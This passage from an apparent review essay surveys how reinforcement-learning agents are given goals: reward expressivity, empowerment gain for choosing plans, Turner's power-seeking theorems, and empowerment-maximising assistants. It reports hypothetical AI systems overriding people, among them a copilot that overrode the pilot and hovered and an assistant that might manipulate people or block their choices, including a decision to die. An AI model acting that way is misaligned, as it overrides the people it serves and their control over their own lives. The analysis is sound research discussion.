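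Changes in one high-level space can also cause changes in another. In another example, a driver earns a dollar by picking up passengers at two hotels and taking them to the airport, and needs ten dollars to enter a club. Each completed trip adds to the driver's wealth, which eventually lets the driver open the club door. Planning stop by stop means searching 3³⁰ sequences, about 200 trillion, to earn the money. If the driver can also treat a whole trip as one action, ten actions are enough, and there are 4¹⁰ sequences of that length, about a million.

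An agent can save further work by solving a high-level problem by itself, as though it could make any high-level change at will. Ringstrom and Schrater call this *sublimation*, and they prove that

$$\kappa(\sigma, y, x) \le \kappa_{\text{alone}}(\sigma).$$

The left side is the chance of success in the full world, and the right side is the chance in the space of digits alone. The inequality holds because any plan in the full world produces some sequence of changes to the digits, and an agent that could choose those changes freely, without the limits set by fire and thirst, would do at least as well. If the badger has picked up the honey without the key, the rule about the bear leaves it no permitted way to finish. The right side is then 0, and the agent can rule out every continuation without looking at the map. A high bound, however, does not guarantee a high chance of success in the full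 world. At the start of the badger's journey the bound is 1, since the digits can change in a permitted order, but the plan succeeds only three times in ten.

### Rival definitions of a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a task is from how a designer conveys it to a learning agent, and they treat reward as a way to convey it. Their results concern *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the agent's latest experience.

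They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of *trajectories*, an agent's possible sequences of states and actions. An ordering can make distinctions that a goal leaves out. On a grid with a goal and a fire, "reach the goal quickly" does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing still, though a designer may greatly prefer the second. The same criticism applies to κ as an objective, because both behaviours have zero chance of success.

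Abel and colleagues prove that, under each of these definitions, there are tasks that no Markov reward function captures. One is to move across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A simplified version of another of their examples shows the reason. An agent passes through two states whatever it does, and has actions 1 and 2 in each. The task is to use each action exactly once. Let V₁₂ be the total reward for taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and similarly for the other policies. Each total is a sum of one reward from each state, so

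$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

The two acceptable policies on the left therefore cannot both score higher than each of the unacceptable ones on the right.

Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward could not express some of the sets, and it could express fewer as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists.

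*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward function can pick out a set of policies as the optimal ones if and only if the set can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and allowing every mixture of them. So no Markov reward function can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

A list of acceptable policies can express tasks that reward cannot, but it is unwieldy. The five-by-five board with five actions has 5²⁵ deterministic policies, about 3 × 10¹⁷. The list also applies to only one environment, because a policy for that board does not specify what to do on another.

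A more compact definition uses *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "fetch the key before the honey, and never enter the fire". An *automaton* can also define a task, using a finite number of internal states that change as events occur. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses *reward machines*, which are automata that also issue rewards. In one example, the agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, and then a blue object that is not a triangle. The machine tracks the agent's progress and issues a reward of 1 at the end.

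These definitions also have limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a run. In a deterministic world, it can therefore sort deterministic policies into only two classes and cannot rank three policies from best to worst. A finite automaton cannot count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes extensions that add counters or other memory, and two counters are enough for any computation.

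Ringstrom and Schrater object that task automata are static, whereas thirst changes with time. The objection is partly about convenience, because a reward machine updates at every step and so could count down a fixed number of hydration levels. But it could not model thirst that increases at random, because its internal state changes by a deterministic rule.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a goal as the set of trajectories that satisfy it. This allows goals about the path taken, such as "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" or "never enter the room". They also define when success becomes certain. If the goal is to reach the lake, success is certain when the agent first arrives. If the goal is never to enter the room, success is certain only at the end of the period, since the agent could still go in before then. Their definition of a goal does not rank the trajectories that satisfy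 it, although their measure of capability can favour early success.

They note that a goal about the path becomes a set of states if each state records the history that led to it. Recording the complete history makes the state space very large, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. A high-level space can store just the part that matters, such as one digit for whether the coffee is finished, but someone has to know which part matters.

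The table compares the definitions on two tests. In the first, the agent must keep to one direction on a map that records only its position. In the second, the designer wants to rank three plans as good, fair and bad in a deterministic world.

| Definition of a task | Keep to one direction | Rank three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward function | No | Often |
| Set of acceptable policies | Yes | No |
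| Ordering of policies or trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal-logic formula | Yes | No |
| Reward machine | Yes | Often |
| Set of satisfying trajectories | Yes | No |
| Task Markov decision process | Only with an added space for direction | Only by speed, among plans that succeed |

### The dispute over reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Ringstrom and Schrater regard the hypothesis as a barrier to progress, mainly because of what reward does to planning. A value function, which gives the expected total reward from each state, is tied to one reward function and one world, so a change in either can make it useless. It also adds up events without recording which ones occurred. For problems with rare rewards and many linked spaces, they know of no way to compute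 value functions for separate goals and add them to get the value of the whole plan. Finally, an agent that merely receives rewards cannot work out why they should matter to it.

They concede that in a deterministic world where every step carries the same penalty, the value function is simply a distance, which is enough to recover whether and when the agent arrives. In other cases, one can still calculate the events from the policy derived from the reward, but this takes a second computation that doesn't use the value function.

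Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also doubt that reward is meaningful by itself. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the reward function represents, just as a sentence has meaning through what it describes. They add that one cannot in general combine goals by combining the behaviours that serve them. Suppose a rat knows one route to a large cheese that passes a blue cheese, and another that passes a pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may go straight to the large cheese and miss the other two. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and plan again. Ringstrom and Schrater avoid averaging by running sub-policies in sequence, but they face a related problem because each sub-policy is the best for its own goal, not for the whole journey. The safest way to the honey, for example, may take so long that the badger dies before it reaches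 water.

The main defence of reward comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They define goals as preferences over histories of observations and actions, and prove that a Markov reward function can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them.
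- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- *Continuity*: if one prospect is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns time. If the same experience t comes before two different futures, it multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Together, the axioms give a utility u for histories of the form

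$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where h is what follows t, and r(t) is the reward for t.

The fifth axiom rules out a preference for keeping to one direction if the agent observes only its own moves. Preferring right-right to right-left implies that moving right is the better continuation, while preferring left-left to left-right implies the opposite. The conflict disappears if the agent's observations include the direction it first took. If reward may depend on the entire history, the first four axioms suffice, because the reward for each event can be the change in utility it brings. But the agent may then need to remember that entire history.

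Bowling and colleagues also criticise defining a goal by a set of policies, because it leaves an intelligent agent with little to do except carry out the policy that defines the goal. Some of the tasks that reward cannot express depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. This dependence weakens part of Abel and colleagues' case, but not the example of using each action once, because there the agent visits both states.

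Their theorem also bears on the claim that the task Markov decision process is free of reward. If r is f_g f_c and γ is (1 − f_g) f_c, the recursion for κ has the same form as the equation above. The probability of success is therefore an expected total reward in Bowling and colleagues' sense, although no designer had to choose the size of the reward. Ringstrom and Schrater's contribution is the linked spaces and the record of events. A designer could combine both with rewards, and Ringstrom and Schrater show how to compute an ordinary value function from the record.

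Only their rule for breaking ties falls outside the theorem, because it violates continuity. The agent prefers reaching the goal in two steps to reaching it in twenty, and prefers either to the fire. But no gamble between reaching the goal in two steps and ending in the fire is exactly as good as certainly reaching the goal in twenty, because the gamble is worse if it carries any risk of fire and better if it carries none. In a particular finite world, a small enough penalty for delay would usually produce the same behaviour.

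A critic of reward can still reject one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. A reward function for the badger would have to specify how much risk of death a given amount of honey is worth. The task Markov decision process doesn't need this trade-off, because the delivery is the goal and survival is a constraint. But the designer has to decide which is the goal and which is the constraint, and the definition would not rank two possible deliveries against each other.

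Ringstrom and Schrater recognise the problem and ask where goals and constraints come from and why they matter to the agent, the same questions they put to defenders of reward. They propose to answer them by comparing the agent's empowerment, or how much it could bring about, before and after it carries out a plan.

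## How a gain in empowerment chooses among tasks

Ringstrom and Schrater concede that replacing rewards with tasks "appears to trade one quandary for another", because goals and constraints now need justification. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, they answer that an agent can work out the value of a goal from its own model of the world. To plan, the agent must predict where each course of action will leave it. Calculating empowerment requires the same predictions, because empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to the states that follow. The agent can therefore use one model both to find which goals it can reach and to compare how much it could do after reaching each of them.

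An agent cannot compute empowerment from a value function alone, because a value function does not record where the agent will end up. A conventional agent that also has a model of the world could compute it, but Ringstrom and Schrater claim that their agent can do so much further ahead, because its model predicts the results of whole sub-policies.

### Building the goal kernel

The agent starts from the list of goals that the affordance function supplies and computes a sub-policy for each one, using only the map. This also gives η(x_f, t_f | x), the probability that the sub-policy, started at place x, ends at place x_f after t_f steps. For each high-level space k, the agent then computes ρ_k, the probability that the space moves from one state to another in t_f steps if only default changes occur. The prediction for the whole world is the product

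$$\tilde\eta(z_f, x_f, t_f \mid z, x) = \eta(x_f, t_f \mid x) \prod_k \rho_k(z_f^k \mid z^k, t_f),$$

where z stands for all the high-level states together and zᵏ for the state of space k. The agent can multiply the factors because a trip affects the high-level spaces only through its length.

The last part of the prediction is the effect of the final action. If the honey badger walks seven steps to the lake and arrives with a hydration level of 3, drinking takes one more step and restores its hydration to the maximum. The goal kernel, G, contains such a prediction for every sub-policy and starting state.

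The simple product applies only if nothing can interrupt the trip. If the badger sets out at level 5, it dies of thirst before it reaches the lake. To cover such cases, Ringstrom and Schrater add a factor for the time of the first interrupting event. They note that the proofs for this method were still under peer review, but that they had checked the results by computation.

Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020), in *Jump Operator Planning*, had already summarised policies by where they start and end, in order to plan sequences of goals that have to come in a certain order. The later paper traces the goal kernel to that work and adds event timing and internal states, such as thirst, that change by themselves.

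### Empowerment over sequences of sub-policies

Computing empowerment over single actions soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With five actions, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences of thirty steps. If the agent instead has four sub-policies that each take about ten steps, a sequence of three covers about thirty steps, and there are only 4³ = 64 such sequences. The agent has to compute the sub-policies first, but it can then reuse them from any starting state.

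Ringstrom and Schrater therefore replace the actions in the definition of empowerment with sub-policies:

$$E_n(G \mid s) = \max_{p(o^n)} I(O_n; ST_n \mid s).$$

Here s is the full state, including the agent's location and all its high-level states, and oⁿ is a sequence of n sub-policies. The output ST_n is the state and time at which the sequence ends. The maximum is over probability distributions on the sequences, as in the original definition.

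An agent that chooses n times among k sub-policies can score at most n log₂ k bits, because only kⁿ sequences are possible. In the example above, the limit is 3 × log₂ 4 = 6 bits. An agent in a large open field where nothing affects any high-level space has no goals, so this measure counts none of the places it could walk to. The measure therefore takes less computation partly because it leaves out outcomes.

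Including the finishing time in the outcome can also raise the score. Suppose an agent has to visit three places once each, in any order. There are six possible orders but only three places to finish, so the agent scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if only the final state counts. If time counts too, and the two orders that finish at the same place take different times, there are six outcomes and the score rises to log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The extra bit comes from control over when the agent finishes, which may not matter to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' assistance policy had a similar surplus from the ability to arrive late.

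### Selecting a plan

The agent next compares its empowerment at the end of each possible plan with its empowerment now. Ringstrom and Schrater call the difference *empowerment gain*, or *valence*, and select the plan

$$\mu^* = \arg\max_{\mu \in O^m} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_\mu \sim G_m(\cdot \mid s, \mu)} \big[ E_n(G \mid s_\mu) - E_n(G \mid s) \big].$$

A plan μ is a sequence of m sub-policies, and O^m is the set of all such sequences. G_m is the goal kernel applied m times, so it predicts the state s_μ in which the plan ends. 𝔼 is the average over the states in which the plan might end. The agent plans over a horizon of m sub-policies, then looks a further n sub-policies ahead from the end of each plan to count what it could do there.

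A small constructed example shows how the rule works. The world is deterministic, the agent can complete each sub-policy only once, and both horizons are one sub-policy long. The agent can fetch a key, eat some berries or enter a pit, so it has three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The key opens a door to two rooms, so after fetching it the agent can eat the berries, enter the pit or go to either room. If the agent eats the berries first, only the key and the pit are left. The pit has no way out, so an agent that enters it has only one outcome, staying there.

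| Plan | Outcomes left | Empowerment afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 4 | 2 bits | +0.42 |
| Eat the berries | 2 | 1 bit | −0.58 |
| Enter the pit | 1 | 0 bits | −1.58 |

The agent fetches the key, although nobody assigned that goal or attached a reward to it. In this sense the rule does choose among tasks, which empowerment alone did not appear to do. The result depends on which goals are on the list, so adding useless switches could change it.

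All three plans start from the same state, so the rule subtracts the same 1.58 bits from each. Ranking them by final empowerment alone would give the same order. The subtraction matters only when the agent compares acting with doing nothing, which has a gain of zero if the world stays as it is. The formula does not include that comparison unless one of the sub-policies amounts to doing nothing.

Once the agent has the key, it can reach four outcomes, or 2 bits. Eating the berries or visiting a room would leave three outcomes, a loss of 0.42 bits, and entering the pit would lose all 2 bits. If the agent is allowed to stand still, it will therefore do so and never use the key, which is the problem of hoarding again. If it has to act, the berries and the two rooms tie for the smallest loss, and the rule does not determine which to choose.

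The gain from the key also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At the start, the rooms are two sub-policies away, just beyond the horizon, and fetching the key brings them within it. In a deterministic world, an agent can already reach anything it could reach after a plan, by carrying out the plan first. So if it looked ahead without limit, and counted states regardless of when it reached them, no plan could have a positive gain. The agent would still avoid the pit, because entering it rules out everything else, but it would have no reason to fetch the key. A positive gain in such a world means that a plan has brought outcomes within the horizon the designer chose.

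### The value of a key

An agent can also evaluate a thing without planning how to get it. It compares two states that are identical except that in one of them it has the thing. For a key recorded by the binary digit σ, Ringstrom and Schrater define

$$V(\sigma = 1 \mid \sigma = 0; G, s, n) = E_n(G \mid s_{\sigma=1}) - E_n(G \mid s_{\sigma=0}).$$

The key might be out of reach, so a positive value is possible here even with an unlimited horizon.

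They tested this formula on a grid with a locked door. They mapped the agent's empowerment at each place with and without the key, then subtracted one map from the other. They did this once looking three single actions ahead and once looking three sub-policies ahead. The agent also had two internal states, which they held fixed.

With single actions, the key added empowerment only near the door, because an open door makes no difference to an agent that cannot reach it in three moves. With sub-policies, the gain extended across the whole grid, so the agent could detect the key's value from anywhere.

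Without the key, the agent could complete only one task, so its empowerment over sub-policies was log₂ 1, or zero, everywhere. It could still walk about, but the goal kernel does not count that. By this measure, an agent that can reliably do one thing scores the same as an agent in the pit, which can do nothing. In this simulation, the gain from the key therefore equals the agent's empowerment once it has the key.

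The comparison shows how far the key's value extends, but not how large it is in bits, because Ringstrom and Schrater scaled each map to a maximum of 1. The longer range is real, and single actions would need a lot of computation to match it, but the simulation does not compare the two methods over equal periods, since three sub-policies cover many more steps than three actions. The agent also does not have to choose between the key and anything else.

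Ringstrom applied the same idea to a lost passport in a talk that Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025) summarises. He explained the owner's panic as a sudden drop in empowerment, because travelling, attending events and returning home have all become impossible. The explanation covers people who value their passports even with no trip planned. It is less helpful when two people lose the same opportunities but only one has to be at a wedding abroad the next day. Explaining why that person panics more requires knowing their goal as well as the number of outcomes lost.

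### Agents that can die

In the example with the berries, the agent could stand still without harm, but a living thing cannot. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, had already used this fact in the design of his Self-Preserving Agent, which has a simulated physiology and no reward signal. Unless the agent finds and carries out policies that serve its needs, it can enter an absorbing state, which it cannot leave. It chooses the sequence of policies with the largest gain in empowerment. Ringstrom presented the design as a proof of principle that an agent can preserve itself without maximising reward.

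Death scores zero here without a special penalty, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original proposal, but only if the designer models it as an absorbing state that ends all the agent's control. If the badger could still walk with its hydration stuck at zero, it could bring about different outcomes, so its score would stay above zero.

Thirst gives the agent a reason to keep acting. A badger that starts at level 10 and does nothing is dead after ten steps, so it loses all its empowerment by standing still. Thirst therefore removes one cause of hoarding, but only for actions that keep the agent alive or able to act. If the agent with the key also became thirsty, it would drink, but would still have no reason to enter either room.

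The value of a drink also varies with the badger's condition. Suppose it is at the lake, loses one level of hydration per step, and could visit four other places that are two, four, six and eight steps away. It looks one sub-policy ahead and ignores trips that would kill it. At level 3 it can drink or visit the nearest place, giving it two outcomes, or 1 bit. A drink restores it to level 10 and brings all four places within range, giving it five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. The drink is worth the difference, 1.32 bits. At level 9 the badger can already reach all four places, so a drink is worth nothing. To capture this difference with a reward for drinking, a designer would have to make the reward depend on thirst and on where everything is.

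Self-preservation is not an absolute rule for such an agent, because the formula averages over the possible results of a plan. Suppose the agent has 2 bits now, and a plan would raise this to 3 bits with probability 0.7 and kill it with probability 0.3. The expected gain is

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 0 - 2 = +0.1 \text{ bits},$$

so the agent would rather carry out the plan than stay as it is, despite a three in ten chance of death. Its sub-policies follow the opposite principle, since each accepts any delay for the slightest reduction in risk. The same agent can thus be extremely cautious about how it reaches a goal and quite reckless about which goal it pursues.

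### The dispute over empowerment as a general principle

Ringstrom defended his position in January 2026, in the last of a series of debates on reinforcement learning that Hadi Vafaii organised at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Sensorimotor AI (2026), he argued that empowerment is necessary because he knows of no other information-theoretic measure that accounts for how a thing's value depends on the agent's situation. Without something like it, he said, an agent has several competing values and no principled way to weigh them. He called this a "hard constraint on theories of intelligence".

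The example of the badger's drink illustrates his point. Water, warmth and money have no common unit, but each affects how much an agent can do, and empowerment measures these effects in bits. This gives the agent an exchange rate among them that no designer had to choose directly. The rate still depends on the goal kernel, because in a deterministic world every distinguishable outcome counts equally. The argument therefore supports the need for a common measure more strongly than it supports using empowerment as that measure.

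Fritz Sommer, another participant, accepted that empowerment is sometimes useful but found it "too compulsive" as a general principle. He pointed out that someone balancing a pole wants it to stay still, so the mutual information between actions and sensory input is low. An upright pole can still score highly as a state because the agent *could* move it in many ways, even if the agent keeps it still, so the example does not count against using empowerment to score states. It has more force against the idea that empowerment describes what the agent is doing, because someone balancing a pole uses their control to produce one result.

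Ringstrom also said that reinforcement learning has no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career. Ringstrom's *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* proposes hierarchical empowerment as a way to *generate* goals for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. But the selection formula only ranks sequences of sub-policies for goals that are already on the agent's list. A new goal can join the list when the agent's model gains a new state space, and Ringstrom and Schrater suggest that the agent could then assess possibilities it has not yet experienced. An agent considering the move would need a model of the new career before it could compute what the move would add to its empowerment.

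Towards the end of the debate, the five remaining presenters designed an imaginary rover that had to survive on Mars, each contributing one component. Niels Leadholm chose empowerment, and Ringstrom chose the ability to reason about time, so that the rover could predict whether its battery would last until it reached its base. Sensorimotor AI concluded that the rover would survive but would not yet know what to do, and that goal-directed behaviour "remained unaddressed". The rover's empowerment component only identified which actions keep the most options open, and did not include Ringstrom's formula for selecting plans. The formula would give the rover some goals, such as charging its battery or finding a tool that lets it do more. By itself, it would make the rover collect a rock sample only if having the sample increased what the rover could do next.

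### Costs and limits

Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their sub-policies are too cautious, and this caution also distorts the agent's judgements of value. Suppose two routes lead to the key. One takes twelve steps and is safe, and the other takes four steps but has a one per cent risk of fire. The sub-policy for the key takes the safe route, because the agent computes it on the map alone. If the badger can go only ten steps without water, it would die on that route. The goal kernel contains no sub-policy for the short route, so the agent treats the key as out of reach and gives no weight to anything behind the door.

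The search for a plan can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though sub-policies make each step cover more time. With ten sub-policies, there are 1,000 plans of three sub-policies each. To evaluate the result of each plan with a horizon of three, the agent has to consider up to 1,000 further sequences, or up to a million in total. Extending both the plans and the horizon by one sub-policy raises this to as many as 100 million.

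The proof for deterministic worlds requires a sub-policy for every place and final action, which makes the search even larger. On a map of 100 places, even one sub-policy per place gives a million plans that are three sub-policies long. Restricting the agent to the goals on its list reduces the number, but the search can still become unmanageable. For example, an agent that has to collect twenty items in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to choose from. Ringstrom and Schrater expect that a smaller set of sub-policies or better ways of discarding bad plans would help.

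In an uncertain world, the agent also has to track all the states in which each sub-policy might end, or estimate them by random sampling. The plan and the sequences used to measure empowerment are both fixed in advance, so the calculation leaves out what the agent could achieve by changing course. Suppose a door leads at random to one of two rooms, and each room requires a different sub-policy to get out. An agent that can see which room it is in before choosing will always get out, but one that has to commit to a sequence beforehand will fail half the time. The formula can therefore undervalue a plan that leads to such a door if the agent is able to adapt.

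## Leaving the task to a human or to a later self

Ringstrom wants empowerment to choose among tasks. Other researchers accept that it doesn't specify a task and argue that this is not a defect, because the task will come from the agent itself, once it has goals, or from a person it assists. Until then, the agent only has to keep outcomes available.

### Keeping options for a later self

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a blog post by Jacob Cannell (2022), states the boldest form of this view. It builds on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as wealth, knowledge and influence. Cannell's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but a newborn child is some thirty years from having children, which is too far ahead for a brain to plan. He thinks evolution therefore gave people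 drives, such as curiosity and a desire for status, that approximate the pursuit of empowerment. He concedes that "empowerment alone can not be the only value", since creatures with no other value would never mate. The feelings that tie people to family and allies are another exception.

In the comments, Cannell put the argument more formally. Suppose a person assigns a value V(w) to each state of the world w and discounts the future by a factor β per step. The best plan then maximises the sum of βᵗV(wₜ). Cannell claims that as β approaches 1, this plan converges to the one that maximises the sum of βᵗP(wₜ), where P measures power over future states. If so, an AI system that plans for the distant future doesn't need a detailed model of what people value. It can maximise their empowerment and let them decide how to use it.

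The claim is more plausible for preparation than for action. Suppose someone's savings grow by 10 per cent a year, and they want to buy the best boat they can afford within the next thirty years. If they are perfectly patient, they wait until year 30 and spend 17.4 times the original sum. An adviser who maximises their purchasing power would also tell them to wait until year 30, but would then tell them not to buy the boat. The two plans differ only in the last of thirty-one yearly decisions, when the person either buys a boat or goes without one.

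### What the theorems about power establish

The best formal support for instrumental convergence comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their measure, POWER, is the average over possible reward functions described earlier. With D for the distribution of those functions, it is

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

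Here V*_R(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s if its reward function is R, and γ is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose an agent must enter one of k rooms and stay there permanently. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its POWER is the average value of the best room, k/(k + 1). For one, three and ninety-nine rooms, POWER is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99, while empowerment is 0, 1.58 and 6.63 bits. If every reward function in D values all the rooms equally, extra rooms increase empowerment but not POWER.

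Turner and colleagues prove that in decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. "Most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least half of the results favour keeping the options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for a small example. The agent in the example maximises its long-run average reward and can stay for ever in any of four states, of which one lies in a dead end, one to the left and two to the right. After shuffling, each of the four is equally likely to hold the highest reward, so the dead end is uniquely best at most a quarter of the time. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for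 Pac-Man to die immediately.

The same example shows why power cannot replace the goal. An agent that sought the largest set of resting places would always go right, but the best place is elsewhere for half of the shuffled reward functions, ties aside. Even when going right is best, the agent has to know which of the two places to choose. The theorem supports Cannell's premise that many goals share their early steps, but it does not establish that a plan for gaining power is also a good plan for any particular goal.

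It also gives every shuffled version of a reward function equal weight, even if no one would ever have that goal. It concerns optimal policies, which Turner uses as a model of highly intelligent agents in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He treats learned policies separately.

### Objections to Cannell and his replies

In the comments on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner compared goals to rivers that all run into the same ocean. He argued that an AI whose only aim was to make him powerful would oppose his using that power, and would have an incentive to persuade him to want nothing else. Cannell replied that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value, and that the system could learn their short-term values directly, which he expects to be easier. This explains the "almost" in his title. But it concedes a good deal, because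 the learned values then have to determine when to give up an option and for what.

Another commenter asked how the formula would distinguish between giving people resources and making them hungrier for power, since both might raise their empowerment for the rest of their lives. Cannell answered that it would be more effective for an AI more capable than humans to create the wealth itself. By this reasoning, people are safe from manipulation only as long as manipulation is less effective than creating wealth directly.

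The commenter JenniferRM asked what the system would do if, after five hundred good years, she decided to die. Cannell agreed that a system devoted solely to her empowerment would oppose this. He later argued that any fully aligned system would prevent suicide, so he counted the case in his favour. Someone else pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. The same difficulty arises when people give up options in milder ways, such as when tourists take a submarine trip or protesters have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell said the tourists were exchanging money for knowledge and a story to tell friends. But if any sacrifice of options can count as a gain in some other kind of empowerment, it is hard to say what would be evidence against his claim.

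A further objection is that channel capacity can be high even when a person has no control over the outcome. An AI could force someone to sit at a box that encrypts their every action and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would carry a vast amount of information to the future, but the person could not steer that future. Cannell's post recognises a related flaw. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation treats that money as already ours. He proposes counting only what an agent could feasibly work out how to do, which would also help with the box.

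A comment on *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023) defends the argument but lists three remaining problems: people care about others, they discount the future, and it isn't clear how to combine the empowerment of many people.

### Assistants that empower a person

An assistant doesn't need goals of its own if it works for someone who already has some. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) presents a simple way to train such an assistant. The computer simulates many random sequences of actions from the current state and measures the variance of the states in which they end. The assistant earns more reward when this variance is larger.

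Variance takes little computation but is only a rough substitute for empowerment. If the person can reach just two points, ten cells to the left or ten to the right, the variance is 100 and the empowerment is one bit. If they can reach any of five neighbouring cells, the variance falls to 2 but the empowerment rises to 2.32 bits.

Du and colleagues tested the idea with people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about setting a spacecraft down gently. A copilot that received a bonus for empowerment helped them land significantly more often than one without it (p < 0.0001). Players also reported more control and better assistance on average, but those differences were not significant. The copilot also received the game's ordinary reward, so the study does not show that empowerment alone is enough. With too much weight on the bonus, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. When commenters on Cannell's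 post raised this problem, he answered that hovering is empowering only over a short horizon, and that with limited fuel and a long mission after touchdown, a safe landing would keep more options open. That is plausible, but in the game as it stood, the designers had to adjust the weight until the craft landed, which required knowing that landing was the goal.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the variance with *effective empowerment*. It drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment and uses what the person actually does:

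$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The human's policy is π_H, the assistant's policy is π_R, and the human's action is a^H. The state s⁺ comes from a randomly chosen later time, which tends to be further away when γ is close to 1.

Without the maximum, the score depends on what a person usually does as well as on what they can do. A person who takes the left path at a fork nine times in ten scores 0.47 bits rather than 1 bit, even though the right path is just as open.

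To estimate the score, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to recognise which future state followed from which situation. One network, φ, receives the state and both parties' actions. Another, φ′, does not receive the human's action. A third, ψ, encodes the future state. After training, the difference between the first two gives the assistant its reward:

$$\big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)} + \text{constant}.$$

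If knowing the person's action makes the later state four times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 2 bits. The assistant learns by trial and error to create situations where this ratio is high, without estimating the person's goal.

### The guarantee and the experiments

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment can set a floor under the person's reward. Let J be the human's expected reward, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a long enough horizon,

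$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

Here β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones (it is not Cannell's discount factor). If β equals e, about 2.72, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees a J of at least 0.5. If β is ten times as large, the same empowerment guarantees a J of at least only 0.05. A higher guaranteed minimum also doesn't mean that the assistant has found the best policy for the person.

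The proof requires three assumptions. The person must choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their expected reward. Every state must be reachable eventually, which rules out irreversible choices. And the person's goals must be spread uniformly over the states, so that no state is more likely to matter than another. For other distributions, Myers and colleagues say that the objective generally needs a correction in favour of states that are more likely to matter. That correction would require information about people's goals, which the method was meant to do without.

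They tested the method with simulated humans. In a grid world, the assistant moved blocks out of the human's way. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as the variance method, though it learned more slowly. In harder versions, with up to ten blocks, it did much better than the variance method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

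| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Variance of end states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

Effective empowerment came first in all three and was the only method that clearly beat the random assistant in any of them. The comparison is less informative because reward inference failed here, and a better method of inferring goals might have come closer. The empowering assistant follows the human's lead. In one kitchen, for example, it waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, though another pot was nearly full.

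### Language models that stop at decisions

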